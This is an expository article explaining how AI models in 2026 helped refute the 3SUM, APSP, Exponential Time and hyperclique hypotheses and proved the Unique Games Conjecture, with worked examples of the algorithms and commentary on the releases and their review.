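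Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, called this a longstanding open problem. The solution is short and mainly uses established tools from probability and information theory. Gurel-Gurevich and colleagues write only that the model generated the initial proofs and that they verified them, then rewrote them to improve readability and add context. They don't include the prompts or the number of attempts, so it is unclear how much guidance the model needed. Several algorithms use the older bound, for example to count a network's spanning trees approximately, but the new bound improves their running times only by logarithmic factors.

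## Three numbers that sum to zero, and shortest paths: hardness assumptions refuted by Claude

AlphaEvolve's gadgets start from a theorem by Håstad about NP-hardness. Researchers had no such theorem for problems that already have a polynomial-time algorithm, so they relied on hardness assumptions to argue, for example, that an n² method can't be improved to n^1.9. Two of the three main assumptions were about 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). In October 2026, a day before OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published faster algorithms for both problems, based on one that Claude had found.

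### The textbook algorithms

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method first sorts the numbers, for example into −9, −4, 1, 2, 7, 8. It then fixes one number, say −9, and looks for two others that add up to 9. It starts with the smallest and the largest of the rest, −4 and 8. Their sum, 4, is too small, so it replaces −4 with the next larger number, 1, and finds 1 + 8 = 9. If the sum had been too large, it would have replaced 8 with the next smaller number. Each fixed number takes at most about n such moves, so the whole search takes about n² steps. Decades of research had improved this only by logarithmic factors.

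APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook method starts with the direct connections. It then goes through the n points one at a time and checks whether a detour through that point would shorten the best route so far between each pair. This takes about n³ steps. The best earlier improvement saved a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n.

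The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm for 3SUM has an exponent below 2, and the APSP hypothesis was that no algorithm for APSP has an exponent below 3.

### How one assumption supported many others

In 1995 Gajentaan and Overmars used 3SUM to explain why many geometric problems seem to take n² steps. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) works through one of their examples, in which a long, rod-shaped robot has to get from one room to another through small holes in three parallel, equally spaced walls.

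3SUM is equivalent to finding a number a in one list and a number b in a second list whose sum is a number c in a third list. In the corresponding rod problem, the first wall has a hole at every a, the last wall has one at every b, and the middle wall has one at every c/2. A straight line can pass through a hole in each wall only if the middle hole is halfway between the other two, which means a + b = c. The rod can therefore get through exactly when the 3SUM problem has a solution, so a fast method for planning the rod's movements would also solve 3SUM fast. Known methods for the rod take about n² steps, which would have been close to the best possible if the 3SUM hypothesis had been true.

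Other problems were similarly tied to APSP. Finding the second shortest route between two points, finding the most central point of a network and comparing two RNA structures by their tree edit distance are all equivalent to APSP, meaning that either all four problems have algorithms whose running time has an exponent below 3 or none does.

Researchers proved these reductions as evidence of hardness, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that the reductions are also algorithms. Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to a problem about triangles in sparse networks, which many had come to regard as one of the field's most reliably hard problems. Claude's algorithm solves a version of that problem.

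### From triangles to a few entries of a matrix product

An intermediate problem called Exact Triangle has three groups of n points each, with an integer weight on every edge between different groups. The task is to find one point from each group such that the three weights between them add up to zero. Trying every triangle takes n³ steps.

A 3SUM problem with n numbers turns into about √n Exact Triangle problems with about √n points per group. Trying every triangle in all of them takes √n·(√n)³ = n² steps, the same as the standard 3SUM algorithm, so any improvement for Exact Triangle also improves 3SUM. APSP turns into about n² problems with n^(1/3) points per group. Because the triangle problems are smaller than the original ones, the saving in the exponent shrinks to half for 3SUM and a third for APSP.

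The next reduction uses remainders. If three weights add up to zero, their sum is a multiple of any prime p. Suppose p = 5, and the edges ab, ac and bc have weights w(ab) = 7, w(ac) = −4 and w(bc) = −3. Dividing w(ab) by 5 leaves remainder 2, and the algorithm handles all pairs (a, b) with this remainder together. For these pairs, the total is a multiple of 5 exactly when w(ac) + 2 and −w(bc) leave the same remainder. In the example, these are −2 and 3, which both leave remainder 3.

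The first of the two numbers doesn't depend on b, and the second doesn't depend on a, so one can record them in separate matrices X and Y. X has a row for every a and a column for every combination of a point c and a remainder, with a 1 wherever the remainder is that of the first number for a and c. Y is defined the same way for b and the second number, with rows and columns exchanged. The entry of the product XY in row a and column b is then the number of points c for which the remainders agree.

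The algorithm considers only a few points c at a time, so X has many rows (N) and few columns (D). Alman and Vassilevska Williams call such a product thin. Only about one pair in p has remainder 2, so with p close to √D, the algorithm needs about N²/√D of the product's N² entries. Some matches are false because their total is a nonzero multiple of p. The algorithm picks a prime that causes few false matches and checks the matches one by one.

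The two obvious ways to compute the wanted entries are too slow to beat the textbook algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. Computing each entry separately takes D multiplications per entry, or N²√D in all, and computing the whole product with the best known methods takes slightly more than N² steps. Claude's approach takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, which is less than one step per entry of the full product.

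### Strassen's recursion and Schönhage's identity

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven and some extra additions. A larger matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks, so the same formula turns one large product into seven products of half the size, each of those into seven smaller ones, and so on. These steps form a tree, with multiplications of individual numbers at the ends of the branches. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the tree has ten levels of branching and 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 282 million, compared with 1.07 billion for the usual method.

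Claude's algorithm branches in the same way but uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The identity computes two unrelated things at once. One is the outer product of two lists of three numbers, x and y, which is all nine products xᵢyⱼ. The other is the inner product of two lists of four numbers, p and q, which is the sum p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + p₄q₄. Computing them separately takes 9 + 4 = 13 multiplications, while Schönhage's identity takes ten.

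The trick is to arrange the four p's in a 2 × 2 square and extend it to a 3 × 3 square in which every column adds up to zero. The q's get a square in which every row adds up to zero. The first nine multiplications are (xᵢ + the p-entry in row i and column j) times (yⱼ + the q-entry in the same place). For x = (1, 2, 3), y = (2, 1, 1), p = (1, 0, 2, 1) and q = (3, 1, 1, 2), they are:

| | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
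|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 2 · 5 = 10 | 1 · 2 = 2 | 1 · (−3) = −3 |
| i = 2 | 4 · 3 = 12 | 3 · 3 = 9 | 2 · (−2) = −4 |
| i = 3 | 0 · 2 = 0 | 2 · 1 = 2 | 3 · 1 = 3 |

The nine results add up to 31. The tenth multiplication is (1 + 2 + 3)(2 + 1 + 1) = 24, and subtracting it from 31 leaves 7, the inner product of p and q. Everything else cancels because the rows and columns add up to zero.

The first cell of the outer product should contain x₁y₁ = 2 but contains 10. The recursion removes these errors. With L levels, it multiplies 2^L pairs of matrices at once, one for each way of choosing the inner or the outer product at every level. The algorithm uses only the pairs with the inner product at exactly m levels and sets all other inputs to zero. Errors in the wanted results could come only from inputs with the inner product at more than m levels, and those inputs are all zero.

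### Why skipping branches saves work

Each of the remaining pairs is a thin matrix product with D = 4^m. Each branch of the recursion follows one of the ten multiplications at each level. An entry of the result requires one particular multiplication at each outer level but all ten at each inner level, because the inner product uses all ten. Computing a single entry on its own this way therefore takes 10^m branches, while computing it directly takes only 4^m multiplications.

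It works for many entries because they share branches. For m = 9, the paper sets L = 19m = 171, D is 262,144, and the algorithm needs one entry in 512. The table sorts the branches that an entry needs by the number of inner levels at which they use one of the first nine multiplications instead of the tenth.

| Inner levels without the tenth multiplication | Branches that one entry needs | All such branches, per entry of the full product |
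|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2,916 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 61,236 | 0.08 |

For the first two rows, it is more efficient to visit only the branches that the wanted entries need. Each wanted entry needs 82 branches, and one entry in 512 is wanted, so this comes to 0.16 branches per entry of the full product. From the third row on, each entry needs thousands of branches, but so many entries share them that visiting every branch adds only about 0.34 per entry of the full product. Altogether, the algorithm makes at most half a multiplication per entry of the full product. Computing the wanted entries directly would take 512.

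Before each multiplication at the end of a branch, the algorithm needs two numbers, each a sum of many inputs. These additions could have made the algorithm too slow, but one sum depends only on X and the other only on Y, so the algorithm computes each sum once and reuses it. To make the time spent on this step negligible, Alman and Vassilevska Williams require N to be at least D¹⁸, which in the example means matrices with more than 10⁹⁷ rows.

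Both authors had already looked for savings of this kind, without success, in other identities, including those of Coppersmith and Winograd, which underlie the fastest known methods for matrix multiplication. Schönhage's 45-year-old identity is better suited because each entry of the outer product appears in only one of the ten multiplications, which leaves many branches to skip. Specialists had therefore thought of the general idea but lacked this identity and the count that shows it works.

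### The size of the improvement

The exponent is now 2.9983 for Exact Triangle, 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Ignoring constants, the new 3SUM algorithm is faster than the textbook one by a factor of n^0.0008, which is about 1.017 at n = 10⁹ and reaches 2 only when n is about 10³⁷⁶. Because the constants are enormous, the algorithm would actually become faster only at even larger n.

The method can give better exponents than these. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe ways to lose less in the reductions. While working with Claude, they also found more complicated algorithms with slightly better exponents, but left them out to keep the paper simple.

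The reductions also give faster algorithms for many other problems, including knapsack problems and tree edit distance, but not for moving a rod. Gajentaan and Overmars showed how to solve 3SUM with an algorithm for moving a rod, and a faster 3SUM algorithm would help only if the reduction went the other way. The same is true of finding three points on a line among n points in the plane. Nobody has a faster algorithm for these problems, but the main reason for thinking that none exists no longer holds.

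### A cryptography task that became an algorithm

According to the paper's closing statement, an Anthropic employee was working on unsolved questions in theoretical cryptography with an internal version of Claude. One question concerned schemes that are secure only if a relative of Exact Triangle is hard for typical inputs, and the employee asked Claude to verify and improve them. Claude instead found a faster algorithm for the supposedly hard problem, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. It did this in the session of 16 million output tokens without human input.

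In September 2026 Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement, offered them compensation, and gave them access to the public version of Claude. Their paper presents essentially the same algorithm, with different parameters and a different presentation. They replaced Claude's reduction from Exact Triangle with known ones, which made the connection to earlier work clearer. They also turned the algorithm into a data structure that returns any single entry on request, and used it to refute three further conjectures about problems in which the input arrives in stages.

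After the paper was written, an internal Anthropic model certified the main results in Lean, including the exponents for 3SUM, APSP and Exact Triangle, along with all the earlier results they depend on. The list of certified theorems doesn't include the versions for real-number inputs, which use randomness.

This is strong evidence of what the model can do in one session. Nobody told it to attack 3SUM, so a person's choice of problem or prompt is unlikely to have contained part of the answer. However, the account of the session comes from the company that sells the model, and the statement omits how many other cryptography problems the employee tried and what came of them.

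### A proof without matrices

Other researchers soon simplified the algorithm. Karingula and Lovett used swarms of AI agents to find a version of the matrix part that takes 7 pages instead of 18. On November 17, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a solution for integers that takes about 5 pages and needs no matrix multiplication.

The algorithm treats each number as the set of positions of the 1s in its binary form. The number 5 is 101 and 2 is 010. They have no 1 in the same position, so adding them involves no carrying, and the set for their sum, 111, is the union of their two sets. This fails when the addition involves carrying, as with 3 and 1, where 011 + 001 = 100. The algorithm therefore repeatedly scrambles the numbers at random, in a way that preserves sums, so that any solution is likely to involve no carrying in at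 least one attempt.

The remaining step is to determine, for each wanted set, whether it splits into one set from the first list and one from the second. The standard method computes this for all sets, from small to large. Chan and colleagues process the small sets once, use the results for every wanted set, and then continue only with the subsets of each wanted set. This saves work for much the same reason as skipping branches in Schönhage's recursion.

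Björklund and colleagues had published this trimmed method in 2010 for a different purpose, so the tools for a short refutation had been available for 16 years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention the method in a remark but do not apply it directly to 3SUM. Someone using the name coldzy17 had also posted an AI-generated solution online, checked in Lean, that appears to use the same approach. The decades of failed attempts now look like weaker evidence of hardness than most people took them to be, although a short proof is easier to look for once one knows that the theorem is true.

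The k-SUM problem is to find k numbers that add up to zero, and the k-SUM hypothesis was that the best possible exponent in the running time is k/2, rounded up. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could improve on this only for k = 3. With the new approach, Chan and colleagues refute the hypothesis for every odd k, so finding five such numbers takes slightly fewer than n³ steps. The hypothesis is still open for even k.

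### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The standard assumption about the hardness of 3-SAT, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm, was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. Under ETH, there is some fixed ε > 0 for which no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. On October 26, 2026, three weeks after the 3SUM result, OpenAI and Anthropic separately announced that their models had refuted ETH.

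*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the same running time for both algorithms, 2 to a power of order n·log log n/√(log n). Both count all of a formula's solutions, rather than only deciding whether one exists, and work for conditions of any fixed length. Ignoring constants, the exponent is 0.66n for n = 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13n for n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. It eventually falls below εn for every ε > 0, which is enough for a refutation, but it does so slowly. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type, however well tuned, can be useful for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

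Anthropic's paper lists Claude as its only author and says the model developed the core algorithm without human intervention, according to the Chinese news report *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI credits an internal AI system. OpenAI's Lean proof has a weaker bound than its manuscript, with (log log n)² in the exponent instead of log log n (Popular AI, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, 2026), but either bound refutes ETH.

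OpenAI also recruited three academics to organize a review by experts. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports, citing *Science*, that they signed no confidentiality agreement and took no payment. Voss adds that Impagliazzo and Paturi are reviewing OpenAI's result. Novaknown objects that AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof and that other copies of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed proof. This matters less than the headline suggests, because Lean's kernel checks the proof and people need to read only the definitions. Experts still have to work out what else the algorithms can do.

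Brunner and colleagues estimate that hundreds if not thousands of lower bounds depended on ETH. They show that most of these bounds still hold, almost unchanged, under an older and weaker assumption, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, this assumption rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^0.99) steps, or 2^(n^c) steps for any other fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are far slower than that, so they don't refute it. Under ETH, seating n wedding guests at three tables took at least 2^(εn) steps for some ε > 0. Under the older assumption, it still takes more than 2^(n^0.99) steps. However, bounds based on the older assumption don't distinguish between running times whose exponents differ only by logarithmic factors.

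In some cases, refuting a hardness assumption leads to better algorithms for other problems. Cluster Editing asks whether a network can be divided into separate, fully connected groups by adding or removing at most k edges. For more than a decade, the best running time grew like 1.62^k. Cao and Chen had conjectured that a subexponential algorithm exists, but other researchers had shown that none exists if ETH is true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proves the conjecture with a method that turns any algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing.

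### A replacement that lasted only weeks

No older assumption was available to support the lower bounds based on 3SUM. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest assuming that the sparse triangle problem is hard when all three groups of points are about equally large, since their algorithm needs one group to be much smaller than the others. In October Fischer proposed another assumption for geometric problems, partly because colleagues were teaching courses that semester and many of the lower bounds on their syllabus had just lost their basis.

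Fischer's note uses arithmetic progressions, such as 5, 7, 9, 11. The k-AP hypothesis was that, when k is at least 4, no algorithm can find k evenly spaced numbers in a set of whole numbers up to N in substantially fewer than N² steps. Reusing the old proof for the rod only requires building four walls instead of three. Fischer thought the hypothesis was credible because methods like Strassen's had worked only for problems that multiply three things together, and a progression of four numbers involves four. The ideas in the note were Fischer's own, and Claude Opus 5.5 and ChatGPT Astra 6 helped with the text, figures and references.

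In November the same two models refuted the hyperclique hypothesis. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, attributes the result almost entirely to AI. ChatGPT Astra 6 produced it in a long chat, and Claude Opus 5.5 then refined it, both with minimal human input.

The main theorem gives a faster algorithm for finding hypercliques. Suppose a host knows which groups of three among n guests get along, and wants to find four guests of whom any three get along. Trying all groups of four takes n⁴ steps. The Hyperclique Hypothesis was that no algorithm could improve on the exponent 4, and similarly for larger groups. The new algorithm has an exponent of 3.99999. Through a known reduction, it also gives a faster way to find arithmetic progressions.

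Counting such groups of four means adding up n⁴ products of the form A·B·C·D, with one factor for each group of three. Earlier theorems had shown that a method can't save anything if it combines all four factors at once, or if it always combines them in the same order, for example A with B and C with D. The new algorithm changes the order from one part of the sum to another. It can do this because of a simple identity:

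u₁₂v₁₂ + u₂₁v₂₁ = u₁₂v₂₁ + u₂₁v₁₂ + (u₁₂ − u₂₁)(v₁₂ − v₂₁)

Here each u stands for a product of A and B, and each v for a product of C and D. Splitting the guests in two of the four positions into ten groups each divides the sum into 100 smaller problems, which can be merged into 55 by swapping indices as in the identity. These involve larger matrices than before, but fast matrix multiplication keeps the extra computation below the amount saved. Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT also rewrites a count as a sum with plus and minus signs and picks the best order for each term, and its paper contains this identity. Fischer describes OpenAI's algorithm as conceptually similar.

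Because the k-AP hypothesis has been refuted, the lower bound for the rod has lost its supporting assumption for the second time. It is again an open question whether an algorithm can plan the rod's path in substantially fewer than n² steps.

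## The Unique Games Conjecture and OpenAI's release of October 2026

The Unique Games Conjecture is the only famous hardness assumption that an AI model proved, rather than refuted, in the autumn of 2026. Subhash Khot proposed it in 2002, and it determines how closely efficient algorithms can approximate many optimization problems. OpenAI published the proof in a release of 722 manuscripts on October 6, about three weeks before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

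### Coloring with one-to-one rules

A unique game is a network in which every point needs a color and every connection has its own rule. The rule pairs the colors at the connection's two ends one to one, so the color at one end leaves exactly one permitted color at the other. For example, take points A, B and C and colors 0, 1 and 2, with 0 following 2. The rules are that B's color follows A's, C's follows B's and A's follows C's. Giving A color 0, B color 1 and C color 2 meets all three rules. If the last rule instead requires A and C to have the same color, no coloring meets more than two of the rules.

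A coloring that meets every rule is easy to find if one exists. One picks a color for the first point, uses the rules to work out its neighbors' colors, and continues outward from there. If this leads to a contradiction, one tries the next color for the first point. But the method stops working if even 1 percent of the rules must be broken. A chain of 100 randomly chosen rules then has a 63 percent chance of including one of these, and the colors worked out after it are wrong.

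Khot's conjecture is that for every ε > 0, there is a number of colors for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some coloring meets at least 1 − ε of the rules from games where no coloring meets more than ε. If so, with enough colors, finding a coloring that meets 1 percent of the rules would be NP-hard even when another coloring meets 99 percent. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) notes that 1 percent is still well above what guessing achieves. With 1,000 colors, a random coloring meets 0.1 percent of the rules.

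### Where the constant 0.878 comes from

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. It is a unique game with two colors, because the color of one endpoint of an edge determines the color the other endpoint must have. In 1995 Goemans and Williamson found a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees about 87.8 percent of the maximum number of edges between the groups.

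Their algorithm uses a semidefinite program to give each guest a direction in a high-dimensional space, pointing enemies away from each other. Two enemies at an angle θ add (1 − cos θ)/2 to the program's score, and the best score is at least the number of enemy pairs that the best seating plan separates. The algorithm then cuts the space in half at random, which separates two enemies at an angle θ with probability θ/180°.

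| Angle between enemies | Score | Probability of separation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.845 | 0.742 | 0.878 |
| 150° | 0.933 | 0.833 | 0.893 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ratio is never lower than in the third row, which gives the guarantee.

Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell showed that this constant is the best possible if the conjecture is true. Their reduction turns a unique game with R colors into a seating problem, using a noise test and an error-correcting code called the long code. The code replaces each point of the game with 2^R guests, one for every string of R bits. To encode color i, the host seats each guest according to the ith bit of the guest's string. The noise determines who is whose enemy, since flipping each bit of a guest's string with probability 0.845 gives an enemy's string.

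A plan that encodes a color separates 84.5 percent of these pairs. A plan that doesn't depend noticeably on any single bit, such as seating guests by the majority of their bits, separates at most about 74.2 percent. Both numbers are in the third row of the table.

A one-to-one rule between two points of the game only reorders the bits, so the same test can compare the codes of neighboring points. The host can separate about 84.5 percent of all pairs if almost all the rules can hold, but at most about 74.2 percent if hardly any can. An algorithm that guaranteed more than 0.742/0.845, or 0.878, of the best plan could tell these cases apart. Without the conjecture, the best NP-hardness result for Max-Cut was 16/17, or 94.1 percent, according to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026).

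The conjecture has the same effect on many other problems. Aaronson summarizes its consequence by saying that it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming. For MAX-3-CUT, OpenAI's proof therefore supersedes the bounds that AlphaEvolve and Ni obtained from gadgets. Researchers were still writing papers that assumed the conjecture when the proof came out. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), from the same month, assumes it in its hardness theorem.

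### Halfway there in 2018

A group that included Khot and Dor Minzer had already proved a weaker version of the conjecture, with 1/2 in place of 1 − ε. They showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games in which some coloring meets half of the rules from games in which no coloring meets more than a fraction ε of them.

The 1/2 comes from using the Grassmann code, which represents an answer as a linear function on a space of bit vectors and records the function's values on every subspace of a fixed small dimension ℓ. Each record has ℓ bits. The test compares the record for one of these subspaces with the (ℓ − 1)-bit record for a smaller subspace inside it. The larger record determines the smaller one, but the smaller one leaves one bit of the larger undetermined, so two larger records are possible. Researchers call this a 2-to-1 game. Choosing one of the two possibilities at random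 gives a one-to-one rule, but a correct answer then satisfies it only half the time.

### A code with a nonlinear decoder

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes in detail how OpenAI's model got from 1/2 to almost 1. Xie used an AI system for the first reading of each paper, but the account agrees with what the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found in the proof on the night of its release.

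The colors in the new construction are strings of ℓ bits. Behind them is a much longer string x, which Xie calls latent, and a fixed map C that decodes x into a color. The map has to meet three conditions:

- Adding a color k to the latent string adds k to the decoded color. This makes it possible to write every rule as a shift, which is one-to-one.
- Adding random noise to the latent string rarely changes the decoded color. A correct answer therefore passes the test almost always.
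- Any large enough family of linear checks on the latent string detects the noise with probability at least 1/8.

A linear map can't meet these conditions, because the checks that detect the noise would include the map's own output bits. A nonlinear map, such as majority voting, can behave differently. If all 101 bits of a string flip, so does their majority. But if a single bit of a random string flips, the majority changes only 8 percent of the time, while the sum of the bits always switches between odd and even.

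Majority voting is not enough to prove the conjecture, because a color needs many bits. With 50 majorities and one flipped bit in each, at least one majority changes 98 percent of the time. The new code has to keep the whole color stable, however long it is, while leaving the noise detectable by the linear checks. It starts with a small block that computes the products x₂x₃, x₁x₃ and x₁x₂, with noise along lines on which the quadratic terms cancel. It then nests these blocks, and the proof bounds how much the linear checks can lose at each level.

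The long code has no such decoder. Each of its correct codewords copies a single bit of the string, and its noise changes every bit independently. In the new code, a color depends on many latent bits, and the noise is suited to the decoder.

The rest of the proof needs the third condition to rule out cheating. Fourier analysis breaks any table of answers into linear patterns. The noise suppresses the complicated patterns, so at least 90 percent of the weight that matters is on simple ones. A theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra about the Grassmann code covers exactly these simple patterns, and the new proof uses it unchanged. Barak, Kothari and Steurer had suggested in 2018 that tests of higher degree might get past 1/2, but couldn't fit them into a full proof. OpenAI's model changed the noise instead, without raising the degree.

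The reduction produces enormous games. The number of colors and the exponent of the reduction's running time both grow like towers of powers as the permitted error shrinks. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Arora, Barak and Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that takes about 2^(n^c) steps, where c approaches 0 as ε does. If the reduction's exponent stayed fixed, this algorithm would solve 3-SAT much faster than even the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

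### What the Lean proof covers

The Lean development has 475 files and proves the full conjecture. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, its main theorem gives a fixed set of colors and a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games. If the formula is satisfiable, some coloring of the resulting game meets at least a 1 − ε fraction of the rules. If it is unsatisfiable, no coloring meets more than a δ fraction. The formal statement also specifies the machine that carries out the reduction, so readers can see how "polynomial time" is defined.

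The files also prove the older theorems: Håstad's theorem on linear equations, the theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra, and the PCP theorem, the 1990s result from which most hardness of approximation starts. Xie found no other OpenAI manuscript among the proof's inputs, so errors elsewhere in the release can't affect the proof.

According to Moshkovitz, OpenAI's papers also prove the best possible hardness results for Max-Cut and for all constraint satisfaction problems without using the conjecture. The model may have come to the conjecture through its work on these results. Xie reports that the summary of the model's reasoning describes the conjecture as a subgoal in a session with a different prompt, which was about how well semidefinite programming can do.

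### Dana Moshkovitz's first reading

Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, Aaronson, had known her. He published the messages she sent him on the evening of the release. She compared the paper to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and thought it impossible to read without AI help. The paper cites earlier work without explaining why that work applies despite known impossibility results, and many of the citations are irrelevant or confusing.

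Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra for a reasonable statement of what the noise test guarantees, and Astra assembled one from claims scattered throughout the paper. She concluded that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and that this code is built by a strange recursion and is unrelated to the long code or its compressed version, the short code. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code, based on half-spaces.

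These are first impressions from one evening, too short a time for a specialist to absorb a proof of this size. But Yuen made similar complaints about OpenAI's August paper on quantum games, which also presents its crucial construction without motivation. The Lean proof settles whether the theorem is true, but the writing is an obstacle for researchers who want to use the new code on other problems. That obstacle was avoidable, since Xie could describe the main idea in a paragraph.

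Aaronson writes that Moshkovitz can at least feel vindicated. She had never doubted the conjecture, while many of her colleagues had.

### Ninety-five pages in three days

On September 11, a friend texted Minzer, a professor at MIT, to ask if he was about to solve a famous open problem. Minzer thought the question was a joke, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). More messages followed, relaying rumors that OpenAI had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and might publish it any day.

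Minzer had spent seven years on related problems. In April, he and his doctoral students Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang had found a proof of a different conjecture from Khot's 2002 paper, but were still writing it up. As Huxiu recounts, they feared that OpenAI's announcement would bury their work, and on September 14 they posted a 95-page manuscript. They noted on its first page that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not yet what they wanted. Some sections contained little more than definitions, theorems and proofs. They posted a polished version on October 8.

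Their theorem is about 4-to-1 games, in which a color at one end of a connection can leave four choices at the other. It shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish 4-to-1 games in which some coloring meets every rule from those in which no coloring meets more than a fraction ε of the rules. The same result can't hold for unique games unless P = NP, because a coloring that meets every rule of a unique game is easy to find if one exists.

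The theorem is useful for coloring problems because it requires every rule to hold. Even if a host knows that three tables are enough to separate all enemies, it is NP-hard to find a plan that uses any number of tables fixed in advance, even a million. Earlier researchers had proved this only for up to five tables. The best known algorithm needs slightly fewer than n^0.2 tables for n guests, or about 16 for a million guests, ignoring constants.

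The older proof for 2-to-1 games could not give this because it starts from linear equations. Elimination quickly finds an exact solution to a system of linear equations if one exists, so the hard cases always include equations that fail. Fei and colleagues start from quadratic equations. Treating each product as a new variable makes an equation like x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = 1 linear, and an additional test checks that the new variables behave like products. This step destroyed a property that the Grassmann code relies on, and the three needed further ideas to restore it, including a second, sparser version of the code. The mathematical ideas are their own, and they used ChatGPT only for polishing and proofreading.

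OpenAI's release contained stronger results on the same questions. *OpenAI Math Collection* has separate entries for 2-to-1 games in which every rule can hold (the theorem Minzer's group had originally aimed for) and for coloring three-colorable graphs. If the rumors were right, the model can't have needed the group's manuscript for the Unique Games Conjecture, since the rumors began three days before the manuscript appeared. But the model did build on Minzer's earlier work, including his theorem with Khot and Safra.

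### 372 problems and 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 21, states that the company began training its model on August 28 and that the model had already resolved more than 100 longstanding problems. Rumors about unique games therefore reached Minzer only two weeks after training began.

The same announcement introduced a group of nine mathematicians, among them Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, who would advise OpenAI on how to release the results. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. The group, AGMAI, advises any AI company that wants its help, takes no payment and has no say in the companies' decisions. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members signed nothing restricting their public statements, apart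 from the usual confidentiality requirements.

The release of October 6 comprised 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Both numbers appear in news reports as the number of results, but many problems have several papers. In theoretical computer science, for example, there are 73 papers on 40 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report these figures for the release as a whole:

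| | Share of the 372 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 63% | 234 |
| Solution of special cases | 27% | 100 |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% | 156 |
| Counterexample | 21% | 78 |

OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems and reported results on roughly one in eleven. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45 percent. The one-in-eleven rate is a better guide to what to expect on a new problem, although it still depends on which 4,000 problems the company chose. Only ten of the results come with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning.

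Lean proofs accompany several of the best-known results in computer science, including the Unique Games Conjecture and the theorem on randomness and memory described below. Coverage is uneven in other fields. Of the 38 prominent problems Xie examined, 19 had a formal proof of the main claim.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error on October 7, the day after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics, and 17 manuscripts with problems out of 722 is a low rate for a first day, but it is only a lower bound because hardly anyone had read the papers yet. Lean catches sign errors, which is a good reason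 to treat the results with Lean proofs differently from the rest.

Some mathematicians objected to the release itself. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics points out that the advisory group's first statement opened by saying AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. The association argues that OpenAI ignored this central advice by publishing hundreds of such results, while relying on the group for legitimacy. OpenAI says that the group's recommendations informed how it released the results, and that it needs to keep testing internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. It has promised to improve citations and exposition in future releases and to fund workshops on the major results.

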